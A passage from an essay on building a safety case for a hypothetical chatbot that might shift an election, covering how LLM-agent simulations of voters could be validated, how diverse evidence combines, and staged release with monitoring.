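Simulations can also be useful without being accurate substitutes for the world. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes distinguished two ways of using a model. In consolidative modelling, the modeller gathers the known facts into one model and uses it as a substitute for the real system. Engineers can do this with an aircraft wing, because they know the physics and can test the model against real wings. In exploratory modelling, too little is known to build a trustworthy substitute, so the modeller runs many versions to see what different assumptions imply. No single run is a forecast, but the results can show that an outcome is possible, suggest hypotheses or reveal which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

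Whether a model is exploratory or consolidative depends on how people use it, so the same program can serve either purpose. The election developer ran one version 100 times and treated the result as a fact about voters, which is a consolidative use of a model fit at most for exploration.

Safety engineers already use simulated agents in an exploratory way. In *Supporting systems of systems hazard analysis using multi-agent simulation* (2013), Rob Alexander and Tim Kelly, the latter a co-author of the paper that proposed confidence arguments, describe a method for groups of separately controlled systems that work together, such as drones, vehicles and command posts. Traditional hazard analysis has trouble with these groups because several small failures may combine in ways that nobody anticipates. The analyst represents each system as an agent and makes some agents misbehave, singly and in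 combination, leaving out combinations that seem too improbable. Software searches the records of the runs for the conditions that led to accidents, and the analyst traces the agents' behaviour to see why. In a case study, the method appeared able to reveal hazards that would be hard to find with traditional techniques.

A simulation can help identify possible hazards even if it is wrong about how often accidents happen, because an analyst can check each hazard afterwards against the design of the real systems.

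The election developer could use its simulation in the same way. Suppose it runs 2,000 versions in which it varies how persuadable the agents are, who talks to whom, and whether agents can forward M's messages to family group chats. In 240 of them the shift exceeds 1 point, and 200 of those 240 include the group chats. The developer had not considered forwarding before. It now has something to add to three parts of the safety case:

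- The list of hazards under C0 gains an entry: voters who never use M may still receive its arguments from relatives they trust.
- C2 gains a defeater: the estimate of the shift assumes that M affects mainly the people who talk to it. This doubt is more specific than the earlier one about an unrealistic network of contacts.
- The research plan gains a measurement: how often people forward a chatbot's political messages, and whether those who receive them change their minds.

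In the diagram, E1 would no longer be a solution under C2. A GSN author could cite the exploratory runs as context for the list of hazards, and an Assurance 2.0 author could mention them in the text that explains the defeater. C2 would then need other evidence, or the developer could remove the hazard by preventing users from forwarding M's political answers.

The runs could also help the developer decide what to measure first. If doubling the agents' persuadability raised the shift from 0.7 to 1.4 points, while every network the developer tried gave a shift between 0.6 and 0.8, persuadability would be the better choice. However, the ranking is only as reliable as the model, and it cannot include factors the model omits, such as forwarding in a version of the program without group chats.

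Taillandier and colleagues warn against using "exploration" as an "escape clause" and set four conditions for exploratory work. The general pattern has to hold across random seeds, reworded prompts and different LLMs, and the work must end in a statement that researchers can test without the simulation. The danger from group chats would meet the last condition, since researchers could study forwarding with real people. The other three seem too strict for hazards. A route to harm that appears with only one LLM may be an artefact, but it may also be the only run in which the agents behaved as people would. A developer could use those three conditions to decide which hazards to investigate first, without discarding the rest.

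### Why finding harm and finding none differ

A simulation can justify an investigation by describing one route to harm that nobody can yet rule out. But failing to find one cannot show that M is safe, because a safety claim covers every route to harm, including those the modeller left out.

Whether an experiment is worth running also depends on how its cost compares with the harm it could prevent. Suppose an experiment on forwarding costs £100,000 and a distorted election would do £1 billion of harm, although any such figure is artificial. If the experiment would reveal the danger in time to prevent it, it is worth running once the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 in 10,000. That was also the developer's limit for accepting a doubt in the Assurance 2.0 example. An unvalidated simulation can't show whether the true chance is above or below this limit. Until that is known, it is reasonable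 to investigate the doubt but not to declare it harmless.

The simulation is equally poor evidence of danger and of safety. A campaigner who cited the 240 alarming runs as proof that M would swing the election would be making the same mistake as the developer. The share of alarming runs, 12 per cent, is not the probability of that outcome, because it depends on which versions the developer chose to try.

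The drawback of this approach is false alarms. Under the strict rules of Assurance 2.0, a program that produced a hundred speculative routes to harm could block a release indefinitely. Alexander and Kelly set aside very improbable combinations, which helps with machines whose failure rates engineers know. For an electorate, the developer would have to rely on judgement about which routes are plausible, ideally the judgement of someone outside the company.

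The asymmetry also has an exception for arguments from extreme cases, which Bankes allowed. If a policy works even under assumptions that are clearly too pessimistic, it should work under realistic ones. A developer could make every agent far more persuadable than any real voter and see whether the shift stayed below 1 point. But the developer has to know something about real voters to call these assumptions pessimistic, and pessimism about persuadability does not make up for a route that the program omits. The earlier proposal to limit M to 0.5 per cent of voters is a sounder argument of this kind, because it makes the most pessimistic assumption possible about persuadability, that M wins over every user.

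A developer who accepts this view could still accidentally treat the absence of simulated harm as evidence of safety. For example, the developer might address each hazard found in exploratory runs, and the safety case might then include the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. This side-claim repeats the mistake if its only support is that the simulation found no other hazards.

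## What could validate a model of AI influence on society

The recurring objection to E1 is that it is not known how closely its agents' changes of opinion match those of real voters. Bloomfield and Rushby's assurance theories and Goodenough's lists of doubts both allow this gap to be filled. Critics of social simulation are less hopeful, and the disagreement is partly about whether a developer could make the comparison before release. Engineers in other fields have long decided how thoroughly to check a simulation based on the stakes of the decision it supports.

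### Grading a simulation by the stakes

NASA (2024) sets out one such scheme in its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B. Assessors rate the simulation's influence on a decision from 1 (negligible) to 5 (controlling), and the consequences of a wrong decision from I (negligible) to V (catastrophic). Together, the two ratings put the simulation in a green, yellow or red box. E1 rates 5 for influence because it is the only evidence for C2. NASA's consequence table covers injuries, damaged hardware and cost overruns, so the developer would have to add a row for elections, which NASA permits. At influence 5, every consequence from moderate upwards is red, so the exact consequence rating hardly matters. Red simulations are clear candidates for the standard's full requirements.

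Assessors then grade five aspects of how the modellers built the simulation and six aspects of how they used it, each from 0 to 4. For validation, the levels are roughly as follows, with invented equivalents for an electorate:

| Level | What NASA requires | Equivalent for E1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Results match the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range and for every output | Matches in real campaigns in which voters used M, across all the electorates that C2 covers |
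| 3 | Results match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range and for all important outputs | Matches in several field experiments with a similar chatbot |
| 2 | Results match a representative system for some important outputs | Matches with experiments in which volunteers talk to an AI |
| 1 | The conceptual model is correct and addresses the problem | Agreement among experts that the design includes the main routes of influence |
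| 0 | Insufficient evidence | No comparison and no such agreement |

E1 gets 0, or 1 from a generous assessor. The match between the agents' starting opinions and a survey does not raise the score, because those opinions are an input. E1 may also get 0 for the origin of its data. NASA treats any data that go into a model as part of the model, and level 1 requires known sources for all significant data. Unless the developer trained the agents' LLM itself, it probably cannot name the sources of the LLM's training data.

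NASA advises against combining the grades. If the developer ran the fifty wordings and twenty networks from the earlier example, its robustness grade might rise to 2, but its validation grade would not change. The same reruns gave C2 a score of 2|8 in eliminative argumentation, which looks more like progress. However, NASA lets each programme set its own passing grades, so a 0 for validation does not by itself exclude E1.

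The American Society of Mechanical Engineers takes a similar approach to medical devices in its standard V&V 40. The modeller states a "context of use", the exact job the simulation does in a decision, and assesses the risk of relying on it. CMAC's *Stage 3*, a guide to model risk in pharmaceutical work, likewise combines influence with consequence to determine how much credibility the model needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended V&V 40 in its own guidance. The consultancy Exponent (2023) summarises that guidance in nine steps. Developers assess whether their planned evidence would be adequate before they generate it, and assess it again afterwards. The election developer skipped the first assessment.

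Neither medical framework fits E1 well. According to FDA slides, V&V 40 implicitly assumes that modellers can compare their results with planned, well-controlled bench tests. The FDA's guidance covers only models built on physics or known mechanisms, which excludes machine learning (Federal Register, 2023). NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard.

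Nuclear engineers have a problem closer to the developer's, because they can't flood a power station to test a simulation of a flood. They compare the simulation with small experiments and then have to argue that the results apply to a full-size plant. Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, sort this evidence in the terms of Stephen Toulmin, whose example about Harry's citizenship appeared earlier. The experimental results are the data, and the claim is that the simulation can predict what would happen at a reactor. The warrant, which justifies the step from the data to the claim, is a scaling analysis showing that the small experiment and the full-size plant behave alike. Backing gives reasons to trust the warrant, a qualifier states how strongly the data support the claim, and a rebuttal describes conditions in which the argument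 fails.

Lin and Dinh grade each experiment for relevance, scaling and the quality of its measurements. In their case study, a simulation of floodwater predicted the forces in two sets of experiments with errors below 6 per cent, within the limit of 20 per cent. They accepted the comparison with a dam break but judged the simulation inadequate on the comparison with solid objects moving in fluid, because that experiment was too small to represent the real flood. In their illustrative figures, which they call arbitrary, insufficient scaling cuts confidence in an experiment's applicability from 100 to 20 per cent.

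Scaling analysis is possible for fluids because they obey known laws. Water in a narrow pipe can represent water in a wide one if the Reynolds number, a ratio that combines speed, width and viscosity, is the same in both. Nobody knows of a similar ratio that would let 7,000 volunteers represent 40 million voters. Even if E1's agents matched the volunteers perfectly, the developer would have good data but still lack a warrant for extending the results to those voters.

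### Credible parts and a credible whole

A developer who cannot test the whole electorate might test the parts of the simulation separately. E1 combines a network of contacts, a response to persuasion and agents who hold opinions, and researchers have data on each. But Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that credible component models do not guarantee a credible combination. They reviewed five credibility frameworks, including NASA's, and found that none offers a systematic way to derive the credibility of the whole from that of its components.

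One reason is that acceptable errors can compound. Suppose the shift in E1 is the product of how many people an argument reaches through the network, how far each of them moves and how much of that movement the agents retain. If each real figure is 15 per cent higher than the simulated one, the real shift is 1.15³ = 1.52 times the simulated shift. This exceeds C2's limit of 1.43, so C2 fails, even though an expert might well accept a 15 per cent error in any one component.

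One component's output can also put another outside the conditions in which modellers checked it. The developer might validate a model of how people respond to persuasion using their first conversation with an AI, but the simulation then applies it to a fortieth conversation with someone whose neighbours have been arguing back. A network based on surveys of who discusses politics with whom may no longer apply once people discuss politics with M instead.

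Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing one component at a time with a simplified version to see how much the result depends on it. This would show the developer which component to study first, but not whether the combined result is right. They write about engineering models and conclude that a full method for judging combinations of components has yet to be developed. Social simulation is unlikely to be easier, since errors in the agents can grow as the agents interact.

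### Tests from the weakest to the strongest

**Reproducing known experiments.** The developer could put its agents through the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The agents' opinions should shift about as much as the participants' did, and the shift should fade as much. If the developer tunes the agents to reproduce the average shift, that match is calibration and gives little evidence that the model is valid. The developer should therefore leave some results out of the tuning, such as the smaller effect when the AI had to write short messages, and test whether the tuned agents reproduce them. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) similarly compares simulated users with the behaviour of actual users instead of asking judges whether the output looks plausible.

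Experiments about candidates come closer to C2 than experiments about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had people talk to an AI that argued for a candidate in a real national election. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. If E1's agents reproduced such results, the developer could remove the doubt that arises because nobody has fitted the agents' response to human data, but the network and the six weeks of campaigning would remain untested.

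**Matching several patterns at once.** Ecologists use this test for agent-based models of animals and forests. *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) argues that a wrong model can easily match one pattern but will seldom match several. For example, a candidate gains 0.7 points if 3 per cent of voters switch to her and 2.3 per cent switch away, or if 0.8 per cent switch to her and 0.1 per cent switch away, but these two electorates would respond very differently to M. Researchers can distinguish them using panel surveys such as the British Election Study, which interview the same voters repeatedly.

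If a simulation also matched how much opinions vary within social groups and how similar friends' views are, it would address the doubt that agents vary less than people, and part of the doubt about the network. But the LLM may have learned these patterns from published research, so the developer would need to match the simulation to precise figures, preferably unpublished ones.

**Predicting field experiments.** The developer would describe a past field experiment to the simulation, withhold the result and compare it with the simulation's prediction. There are plenty of results to use:

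- Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments and put the best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate at zero. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.
- Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised about $2 million of advertising in a Texas governor's campaign. Heavy television advertising raised the candidate's support by roughly 5 points, but most of the effect soon disappeared.
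- Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) showed eight months of digital advertising against Donald Trump to a random part of a sample of two million voters. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump, with no detectable effect overall.
- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) had randomly chosen users leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The effects on turnout and on opinions of the candidates were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

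Success here would refute D1, the defeater that nobody has compared the simulation with real changes of opinion, provided that the result still supported C2. But a simulation whose agents never changed their minds would also predict most of these results correctly, and it would make M look harmless. E1 would therefore have to predict the exceptions as well, especially the rise and fall in Texas. The studies are less useful for checking whether intentions become votes. American records show who voted, but the ballot is secret, so researchers have to ask people whom they chose.

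**Predicting an event before it happens.** The developer could publish a forecast and a criterion for success, then release M in a few randomly chosen regions during a local campaign. The forecast must be of the difference M makes. If E1 correctly predicted that a candidate would win 52 per cent of the vote, that would be little evidence about M, because an ordinary opinion poll might have given the same figure. A correct forecast of the difference could not come from memorised results. It would test the agents, the network and the response together, and would reduce the catch-all doubt that the simulation omits something important. No existing data can be used for this test, so every forecast needs a new campaign and exposes some real voters to M.

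### A protocol for simulations with language-model actors

Modellers can do useful checks before any of these comparisons. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which LLMs play AI developers, funders and a regulator, to see what happens when the organisations that test AI models keep their test questions private. In the simulation, private questions narrowed the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction on ten of thirteen tests and widened it on the other three.

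Their protocol separates two questions. The first is whether the simulation is a reasonable laboratory, and for this they rate each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored or stipulated. They then ask whether the particular finding survives attempts to break it:

- They replaced the LLM actors with simple rules, and the direction of the effect stayed the same on twelve of the thirteen tests.
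- They removed the supposed cause, a difference between how public and private questions are weighted, and the stable pattern disappeared.
- They repeated the runs with two other LLMs, using three random seeds for each.

The election developer could copy most of this. It would have to rate the agents' response to persuasion as stipulated, which would immediately warn readers. It could replace M with a chatbot that discusses gardening and check that the simulated shift disappears, as it should. It could also adopt the design rules in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which bar researchers from telling agents that they are in an experiment or using prompts that presuppose an outcome, and require a condition calibrated to human data.

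A simulation can pass nearly all of these checks without any comparison with real behaviour. Dave and colleagues acknowledge this about their own simulation, which they place below the "gold standard" of predicting new real-world data because no comparable real market exists to test it on. They use it to generate hypotheses. Their protocol therefore supports the robustness audits described earlier but does not remove D1.

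### Obstacles to a convincing test

Too few comparable campaigns exist to give the developer the confidence it needs. In the more lenient Assurance 2.0 calculation, the chance that real voters were more than 1.43 times as persuadable as the agents had to be below 1 in 500. If each campaign were an independent trial of the simulation, and the developer had no other reason to trust the simulation, the developer would need about 1,500 successes without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Good prior reasons to trust the simulation would reduce that number, as similar reasons do for aircraft, but aircraft makers get theirs from the design.

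A current LLM may also have learned the Texas results, published in 2011, from its training data, and could reproduce them without modelling voters at all. The developer can guard against this by using unpublished experiments, or an LLM whose training ended before the results came out. GPT-4's success on unpublished survey experiments suggests that an LLM can pass such tests. But an LLM may still have absorbed the general lesson that campaigns rarely change votes. Testing an older LLM also validates only that LLM, so the developer would have to repeat the test after replacing it.

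The effects are also very small. Suppose researchers offer M to one group of voters and withhold it from another, and each candidate has about half the vote. They would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the usual level of significance. To distinguish E1's 0.7 points from the limit of 1 point, they would need about 436,000 in each group. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would lower these numbers, while randomising whole towns would raise them.

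With a smaller sample, an inaccurate simulation can pass. For a comparison to count as favourable, NASA requires at a minimum that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurements overlap. A field study with a range of −1 to 3 points for the real shift would overlap with E1's result, but also with a result of 2.5 points. The developer should instead require the study's whole range to lie below 1 point.

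Finally, M is a new kind of persuader. The field experiments above tested canvassers, advertisements and social media, none of which can answer a voter's particular objection at any hour for six weeks. The experiments' relevance, in Lin and Dinh's terms, is therefore doubtful. Voters may also change once they are familiar with such a persuader, perhaps by growing suspicious of it or relying on it. NASA asks modellers to record obsolescence criteria, the changes in the real system that would make a model invalid. The release of M could be one such change for E1.

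### Testing a narrower claim

These obstacles apply most strongly to C2 as the developer wrote it, a claim about a whole electorate. Validation is always for a stated purpose and range, so the developer can respond by claiming less, which is accepted practice. In its slides on V&V 40, the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) tells modellers who cannot carry out their validation plan that they might need to redefine the context of use.

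Suppose the developer caps access so that at most 10 per cent of voters can discuss politics with M. If M affects only its users, a shift of 1 point in the electorate requires a shift of 10 points among users, and E1's result of 0.7 points corresponds to 7 points among users. The developer can then make the narrower claim that M shifts vote intention among its users by less than 10 points over six weeks. To distinguish 7 from 10, researchers need about 4,400 people in each group instead of 436,000. Because the claim concerns intentions, they can run the experiment in any six-week period before release. If the simulation is right, about 300 participants would change their intentions. The researchers could have M argue for different candidates to different people so that these changes largely cancel out.

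The range has to be narrow in other ways too. The effects that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues measured in Canada and Poland were about two and a half times those in the United States, a bigger difference than E1's margin allows. An experiment with American voters would therefore not validate the agents for a Polish election. Volunteers may also differ from the people who would choose to use M, although the developer could recruit from users of its earlier models.

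The experiment would give the developer solid evidence about individual users, and the simulation would be somewhat more credible if it had predicted the result in advance. To draw a conclusion about the electorate, the developer must still assume that M's users do not pass its arguments on to other voters. The main reason for simulating 10,000 voters was to include the conversations between them, and this experiment cannot check that part of the simulation.

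## Whether other evidence can make up for an unvalidated model

The experiment on M's users and the simulation behind E1 have different gaps, so a developer might argue that together they support C2, even though neither does alone. The developer might instead make the simulation pessimistic, or release M to a few people and watch what happens. Any of these approaches would let the developer proceed without first validating the simulation.

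### Several lines of evidence

Engineers often fit two components of different design so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, ask whether diverse arguments can raise confidence in a similar way. For a claim C and two pieces of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for how much the second piece adds:

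P(C | E1, E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C, E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which E2 multiplies the confidence in C that E1 already provides. The formula comes from expressing the probability of both C and E2, given E1, in two ways. E2 adds most when it is unlikely given E1 alone but likely if C is also true. After a program has passed many tests, for example, another pass is already expected, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a different kind of check, such as analysing the code without running it.

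In the earlier calculation, E1 raised a neutral reader's confidence in C2 to 70 per cent if the simulation had an even chance of being valid. The table shows what three possible second pieces of evidence would add. The probabilities are invented and assume that E1 has already given a reassuring result.

| Second item | Chance of a reassuring result if C2 is true | Chance if C2 is false | Factor | Confidence after both |
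|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation using a similar LLM | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 70% |
| Simulation with entirely separate errors | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.21 | 84% |
| Experiment on M's users | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 91% |

A developer that counted two simulations as two independent lines of evidence would be claiming what the middle row shows. The top row is more realistic. Two LLMs from different companies have learned from much of the same text, including the research that found campaigns change few votes, and both companies have trained them to be agreeable. If the developer also reuses its voter descriptions and network, the second simulation will repeat most of the first one's mistakes. LLMs sometimes fail differently, as Ye and colleagues found when they changed the format of a prompt, so a second simulation may add a little more than the top row suggests.

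The experiment adds more because real people do not share the LLM's errors. If the agents resist persuasion only because of their training, that does not affect how the participants respond. But the experiment could share other faults with E1. If the same team wrote M's instructions for both and made M less forceful than the released version, both results would be too low.

Most of the confidence in the bottom row also comes from the experiment. Without E1, the experiment would raise a neutral reader's confidence to 82 per cent. Adding E1 raises it to 91 per cent if the simulation has a 50 per cent chance of being valid, raises it to 86 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent, and leaves it at 82 per cent if the chance is zero.

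### When a second argument lowers confidence

The most detailed study of combined arguments is Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). They modelled an expert who wants to know whether a safety system fails less than once in a thousand uses. The expert has two lines of argument, or "legs". One is a long series of tests without a failure, which is misleading if the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct, is faulty. The other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which is misleading if the specification is wrong.

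In one example, each leg alone leaves the expert with 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and the two together reduce it to 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4 per cent. The gain depends heavily on whether the legs fail together. In another example, the expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle would still be correct then, the remaining doubt is 0.02 per cent, but if the oracle would also be faulty, it is 9.8 per cent.

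Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which additional favourable evidence reduced confidence. In one, the expert starts with 80 per cent confidence in the system. A successful proof alone raises this to 96.6 per cent, and successful tests alone raise it to 99.96 per cent, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it from 99.96 to 96.7 per cent.

This happens because the expert initially thought that the system had only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect and that the specification had a 0.03 per cent chance of being wrong. The tests suggest that the system has tiny flaws that rarely cause failures. But a system with such flaws would almost never pass a proof against a correct specification, so once it passes, almost certainly either the system is perfect or the specification is wrong. The probability of a wrong specification rises to nearly 4 per cent, and this expert expects a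 system built to a wrong specification to fail often.

Littlewood and Wright accept that some of these starting beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would run into the problem. The pattern could still occur with E1. In the earlier example, a reassuring result had a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so it counted slightly against C2. Adding that result to the experiment would lower confidence from 82 to 81 per cent.

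### Whether a weak line may stay in the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) introduce a rule for combining diverse lines of evidence in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. It is part of a method that largely replaces their two earlier rules, which gave very low figures for almost any large argument. If the lines are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of the doubts left by each line. With 95 per cent confidence from testing and 90 per cent from code analysis, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5 per cent. If one line removes only concerns that the other has already removed, confidence is the higher of the two figures. Two lines at 49 per cent each could therefore give anything from 49 per cent, if they overlap completely, to 98 per cent, if they do not overlap at all.

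The author also has to multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim that the lines are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result falls from 99.5 to 89.5 per cent, which is lower than for testing alone. The rule can also overstate confidence. Two worthless simulations that each leave a neutral reader at 50 per cent would together produce 75 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby would exclude such evidence because they first check whether each item distinguishes the claim from its negation.

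They also reject the idea that a reader who dislikes one line can rely on the other. In Assurance 2.0, the parent claim holds only if every line under it is sound. Suppose the experiment, with suitable side-claims, were enough to establish C2. If the developer then added E1 as a second line when nobody had compared the simulation with real opinion changes, C2 would no longer be supported. The developer would do better to delete E1 or mention it only in the accompanying commentary.

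GSN is more permissive, since experts may decide that a goal still holds when one of its several supports is weak. Someone who uses probabilities would also keep E1 and give it the small weight it deserves. Someone who uses eliminative argumentation would keep it only if it removed a doubt that the experiment left open. The most obvious such doubt is about conversations between voters, but that is the part of the simulation with the least supporting evidence.

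Researchers could settle much of this by running both simulations, and small experiments with volunteers, on past campaigns with known effects and comparing the errors. If both simulations underestimated the effects of the same campaigns, a safety case should count them as one line of evidence. If the simulations' errors were unrelated to the experiments' errors, E1 would deserve some weight alongside an experiment.

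### Deliberately pessimistic assumptions

An inaccurate simulation could still support C2 if the developer knew that it overstated harm, as in the arguments from extreme cases that Bankes allowed. With a simulated shift of 0.7 points, the developer would only need to know that the real shift was no larger.

To be pessimistic, the developer might make every agent twice as easy to persuade as the people in an experiment. But agents who are easier for M to persuade may also be easier for their friends to win back. Suppose that among real users, M persuades 2 per cent of the unpersuaded each week, and friends win back 10 per cent of the persuaded. Among the agents, the figures are 4 and 50 per cent. After six weeks, 8.9 per cent of the real users are persuaded but only 7.3 per cent of the agents, so the simulation understates the harm even though its agents are easier to persuade in every conversation.

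The developer can fix this by assuming that friends win nobody back. The simulated figure then rises to 21.7 per cent. This is an upper limit within this small model, because the total can only grow when M persuades more people or friends win back fewer. In a simulation with thousands of interacting agents, the developer may not know which direction is pessimistic for each setting, and that direction may depend on the other settings.

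Littlewood and Wright met a related difficulty in a much simpler model. To be conservative, they assumed that any system would pass a proof against a wrong specification. But this assumption also makes a successful proof a reason to suspect that the specification is wrong, and they suggest that such assumptions may have contributed to their odd results. They call their assumptions conservative only "rather tentatively".

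Influence that spreads from voter to voter is harder still to limit. Suppose that each persuaded voter wins over R others on average, that each of those wins over R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is:

total shift = direct shift / (1 − R)

The earlier cap of 0.5 per cent of voters limits the direct shift to 0.5 points, so the total stays below 1 point if R is below 0.5. If R is 0.8, the total could reach 2.5 points. If R is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit, and the spread stops only when there is nobody left to persuade. An R of 0.5 seems high for a chatbot's political arguments, but nobody has measured R for M. R could rise during a campaign, for instance if newspaper reports that M was changing minds led more people to repeat its arguments.

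All of the approaches to safety cases allow pessimistic assumptions in principle. Hawkins and colleagues would accept a deficit that could only make the system safer than claimed. In Assurance 2.0, the developer would need evidence for a side-claim that the simulated shift is at least as large as the real one. Critics of social simulation could also accept an extreme case, but single conversations like Shanghai AI Lab's would not show that the case is extreme.

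Comparisons with whole campaigns would be better evidence. But even if a simulation overstated the shift in opinion in all ten campaigns tested, it could still understate the shift in up to 26 per cent of campaigns, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The developer would also need to include campaigns in which opinion moved a long way, since an understatement would do the most harm there. Measuring R in towns that received M at different times would help more than further conversations with volunteers.

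### Limited release with monitoring

A developer who cannot justify a full release may be able to justify a small one and learn from it. Aircraft makers do this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It starts from the probability p that a system contains no dangerous fault, and then assumes the worst about how often a faulty system would fail. If the system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run without failure for k times as long again is at least the smallest value of:

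[p + (1 − p)x^(k+1)] / [p + (1 − p)x]

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. Since nobody knows x, the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer:

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault (p) | Lowest chance of another equal period without failure | Lowest chance of ten times as long without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
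| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that combining this method with the gradual start to service described earlier might reduce the testing needed from a billion hours to ten thousand.

The method depends on p, and the developer has nothing like an aircraft's design to estimate it from. If the developer took p from E1, the release plan would again depend on the unvalidated simulation. With a p of 10 per cent, a first month without incident is weak evidence about the second. The calculation also assumes that later periods resemble earlier ones. A month without incident in spring is a poor guide to the last week of an election campaign, and giving M to ten times as many people may change how its arguments spread.

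A dynamic safety case is one that its authors keep checking against information from the system in use. They decide in advance which measurements bear on each claim and what results would make them revise the argument or withdraw the system. This is attractive for frontier AI because models and their uses change quickly. In their templates for systems that use machine learning, Bloomfield and colleagues ask authors to argue that each change is adequate, that engineers have carried it out correctly and that the organisation has the means to manage it. A new version of M would count as a change, and the weeks of experience with the old version would not automatically apply to it.

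#### Detecting, attributing and reversing a shift

A 1-point shift in vote intention is harder to detect than an aircraft crash, because the difference between two opinion polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. A scandal or a debate in the same week could also move the polls.

The developer can do much better by using the limited release as an experiment. Suppose the country has 40 million voters and the developer gives access to 200,000 of them, chosen at random from a waiting list. It then surveys 4,800 users and 4,800 people still waiting. The difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 2 points, and because selection was random, a scandal should affect both groups alike. If the measured difference is 4 points, the true figure is probably no higher than 6. If 5 per cent of voters had access, the direct shift would then be at most 0.05 × 6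 = 0.3 points, and the total would stay below 1 point unless R was above 0.7.

The first stage of this plan relies on the cap on access, and the second relies on measurements of real users. E1 supports neither, although the simulation could still suggest what to monitor, such as how often people forward M's answers. The plan's main gap is again M's influence on people without access, which would make the survey underestimate M's effect. Releasing M to whole towns would avoid this, but the developer would need many towns and much larger surveys.

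Reversal is the hardest part. The developer can switch M off within minutes, but that doesn't restore anyone's earlier opinion, and some people will already have voted by post. If the developer switched M off a month before the election, how much of the damage was undone would depend on how fast the effect fades in the first weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure this, but the developer could do so by surveying early users again two and six weeks after their access ends.

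For M, detection, attribution and reversal all have to succeed. The seven-day cyber claim that Barrett and colleagues studied also needs three steps to succeed. Because each step depends on the ones before it, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the illustrative figures of 48, 81 and 56 per cent is exactly right for that claim. The result is about 22 per cent, before any allowance for whether the three steps are sufficient. Multiplying in the same way for M, even 80 per cent confidence in each step would give only 51 per cent.

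Hawkins counts monitoring as an acceptable answer to a challenge, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept staged release when there is good reason to be confident in the first stage. Critics of social simulation should have little objection, since monitoring and staged release provide evidence from real people. Under the strict rules of Assurance 2.0, a promise to notice problems would still not be enough to justify a wide release, because the developer would also need evidence that it would notice them in time.

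A rehearsal could provide some of that evidence. During a local campaign, a party could advertise heavily in a few randomly chosen towns, and the monitoring team would have two weeks to work out which ones. If independent surveys showed that the advertising had moved opinion by several points and the team had missed it, the developer could hardly rely on the same system to catch a shift of 1 point.
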